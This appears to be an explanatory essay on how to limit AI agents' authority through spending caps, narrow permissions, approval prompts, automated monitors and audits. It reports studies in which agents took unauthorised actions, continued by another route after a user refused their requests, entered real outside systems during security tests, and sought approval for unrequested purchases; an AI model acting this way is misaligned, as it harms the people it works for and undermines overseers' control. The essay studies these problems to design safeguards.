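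*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI agents take actions their principals have not authorised, which operating limits are meant to prevent. They built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and ran each task with four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

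The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protection against hackers is not enough. Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on known failures and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, so the 19.2% rate is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models undergoing security tests had entered real outside systems. In some cases the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The instructions did not keep the models inside the test environment, but a network that blocked outside connections would have, whatever the models believed about their surroundings.

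### Limits in use and limits proposed

Payment companies can enforce limits without relying on the agent to understand them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a user's wishes in digitally signed "mandates". A user who will be away can sign a mandate that states what to buy, the highest price and a deadline, while a user who is present signs the final basket. Stripe, a payments company, offers agents a payment token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. These limits control an agent's spending better than its choice of product. For example, a mandate for running shoes under $120 won't stop the agent from ordering the wrong size.

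Narrow permissions limit an agent's access to files and accounts. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes giving agents their own identities instead of having them use the identity of the person they act for. Records would then show whether the person or the agent had deleted a file. The paper also proposes that the system check every action against the authority the person delegated, including the purpose of that delegation.

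Permissions tend to spread unless they expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Siri, an older assistant. Users had let it listen for the words "Hey Siri", but it allegedly also recorded conversations in which nobody had said them. Apple paid $95 million to settle the case without admitting liability.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still defeat their purpose. A software practitioner interviewed for the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended boundary. Blocking one command is not enough if the user objects to the result.

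Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. Irreversible actions, such as a large payment or a permanent deletion, are the obvious places for a checkpoint.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that agents have neither. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use. A general-purpose agent has no single intended use, so it may fall outside the category until someone gives it a high-risk task, such as screening job applicants.

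A more ambitious proposal would cap agents' autonomy. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how rigidly a model keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would train simple detectors to identify these traits in the model's internal activity, then shift that activity to strengthen or weaken the traits. Regulators could set a maximum level of these traits for each industry, and a ceiling that no developer may exceed.

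Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their method still needs testing. Even if it works, only someone with access to the model's internals could check whether an agent complied. The degree of autonomy is also an imperfect proxy for risk. An agent that often asks for guidance can still delete a folder in its first step, and a $50 budget caps the spending of even a very persistent agent.

### Whether people read what they approve

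Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, so they seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands.

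Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by replacing one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to people, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, which it was about to make the default.

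In a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. But people do better when they expect danger. The players knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas someone at work may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

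In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Excluding a harmless call to an airport, which most of them allowed, the rate was 32%. About a third let the agent buy a $25 lounge pass that the task did not include.

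Some of the people who approved extras may have read the request and liked the idea, especially as the money was not real. But an agent that can get approval for extras can turn a request to plan a trip into a series of small sales. A budget for the whole trip would limit this better than asking the user to approve each purchase.

In Yan's study, another group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the agent asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two thirds of them. Letting people set their own rules did little to protect them, because most of the rules only postponed the decision until the agent asked.

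Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn the protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were among those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine whether the script installs a program or deletes a folder.

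Agents also fail to ask when they should. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted their principal before finishing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. More cautious agents may have been more likely to ask, so this does not show that asking caused the difference.

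A better system would ask less often, and about effects instead of commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. So for a large purchase, the system could ask the buyer to enter the expected price before showing the agent's choice.

Automated checks can handle routine requests, but if one model reviews everyone's actions, a dangerous command that it fails to recognise will get through for every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that users cannot always control such checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

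### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company's agent makes 30 purchases a minute of up to $200 each. If a fault makes it buy the wrong goods and someone stops it after ten minutes, the company can lose up to 30 × $200 × 10 = $60,000. An employee with the same $200 limit who makes one purchase every two minutes can lose at most $1,000 in that time. Capping the agent's spending at $1,000 per ten minutes would make the worst losses equal.

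| Buyer | Worst loss in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Employee | $1,000 |
| Agent without a cap | $60,000 |
| Agent with a cap of $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 copies, each with a cap of $1,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000 copies that also share a cap of $20,000 | $20,000 |

If the company runs 1,000 copies and all of them make the same error, the individual caps still allow a loss of $1 million, so the company also needs a group cap. The payment system has to check the shared total before it approves each purchase, because 1,000 copies at full speed would spend $20,000 in a fifth of a second. A program that added up purchases every minute would detect the overspending far too late.

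The two caps also depend on someone noticing the fault within ten minutes. If one agent runs unattended for eight hours, its individual cap resets 48 times and the loss can reach $48,000. A daily cap of $5,000 would prevent most of that.

The agent and the employee can have the same worst loss but different average losses. If the agent has such faults only a tenth as often as the employee and each fault uses up the whole cap, their average losses would be equal with the agent's cap at $10,000. A more reliable agent can therefore reasonably have a higher limit, though the company might still prefer the lower cap if it could not easily afford to lose $10,000 at once.

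### When to loosen a limit

The company would need a record of the agent's errors before it raised the cap. Under the formula used for driverless cars, 3,000 purchases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. The agent could make them in 100 minutes. The formula assumes that the purchases are independent, but 3,000 orders for printer paper from one supplier on one afternoon are closer to a single test. A useful record would cover several months, different suppliers and some sellers who try to cheat.

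An AI agent's performance can depend heavily on its setting. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in the offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The second office trial would have been a poor reason to raise the system's spending limit.

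The number of actions that users have approved is a poor measure of an agent's reliability. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Better measures would be the number of returned goods, complaints, and attempts to exceed the mandate, including those that the payment system blocked. An agent that tries to overspend every week has not shown that it is reliable enough for a higher cap, even if every attempt was blocked.

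Operators should also loosen limits one task at a time and in small steps. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates one kind of basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI did not hand over the tasks that the models failed. A company that caps its agent's purchases at $200 could likewise raise the cap to $400 and wait before raising it further, since small purchases are little evidence of how the agent would handle one for $20,000.

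Someone other than the developer should check the record where mistakes could do serious harm. When Anthropic improved its automated check, the research company Apollo Research tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. This result is more convincing than one from known attacks, because Anthropic could not have adjusted the check to pass the test. For purchases, a bank or card company already sees every payment and could keep the record.

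Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything those agents do.

A new version of a model makes part of its track record irrelevant, as with driverless cars. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, and a change that large may affect other behaviour too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model exceeded its authority in 10.5% of runs and another in 26.6%, with the same harness and effort level. Those models came from different developers, so successive versions of one model may differ less, but a principal can't assume they will.

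Making each new version start again from nothing would be too strict. If a developer released a new version every two months and each faced a three-month probation, no version would ever complete it. The company could instead replay several hundred past tasks in a simulation, compare the new version's choices with the old one's, and halve the new version's spending cap for the first few weeks. Lowering the cap automatically matters because, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, users tend to expect an agent to behave as it did before, which affects what they stop checking.

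### The case against limits

Strict limits can cancel the benefit of using an agent. If the company needs 300 items at $200 each, its agent could order them in ten minutes, but a cap of $1,000 per ten minutes would stretch this to about ten hours. The company can avoid the delay by approving the list, the supplier and the total in advance, and applying the cap only to other purchases. Advance approval doesn't work when the agent has to find out what to buy, which is often the reason for using one.

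Interruptions can also slow work. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, programmers who use the automated check instead of approving each action submit about 25% more code changes. These programmers may already have been more productive, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

Compulsory tests and audits would favour large firms. If an audit costs $50,000, a company with 1,000 agents pays $50 for each, while a shop with one agent pays the full amount and will probably do without the agent. Regulators could reduce this advantage by exempting agents that can do little harm, such as those with a small budget and no power to delete or publish anything. A developer could also have a common setup audited once for all its customers, although each customer would still have to check any permissions it had added.

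The most serious objection to limits is that they lead people to evade them or to use agents where the company can't see them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and an employee whose company bans agents can still run one from a personal account. A spending cap enforced by the bank is harder to evade because neither the agent nor an impatient employee can switch it off. It also interrupts nobody until the agent reaches it, so employees have less reason to evade it.
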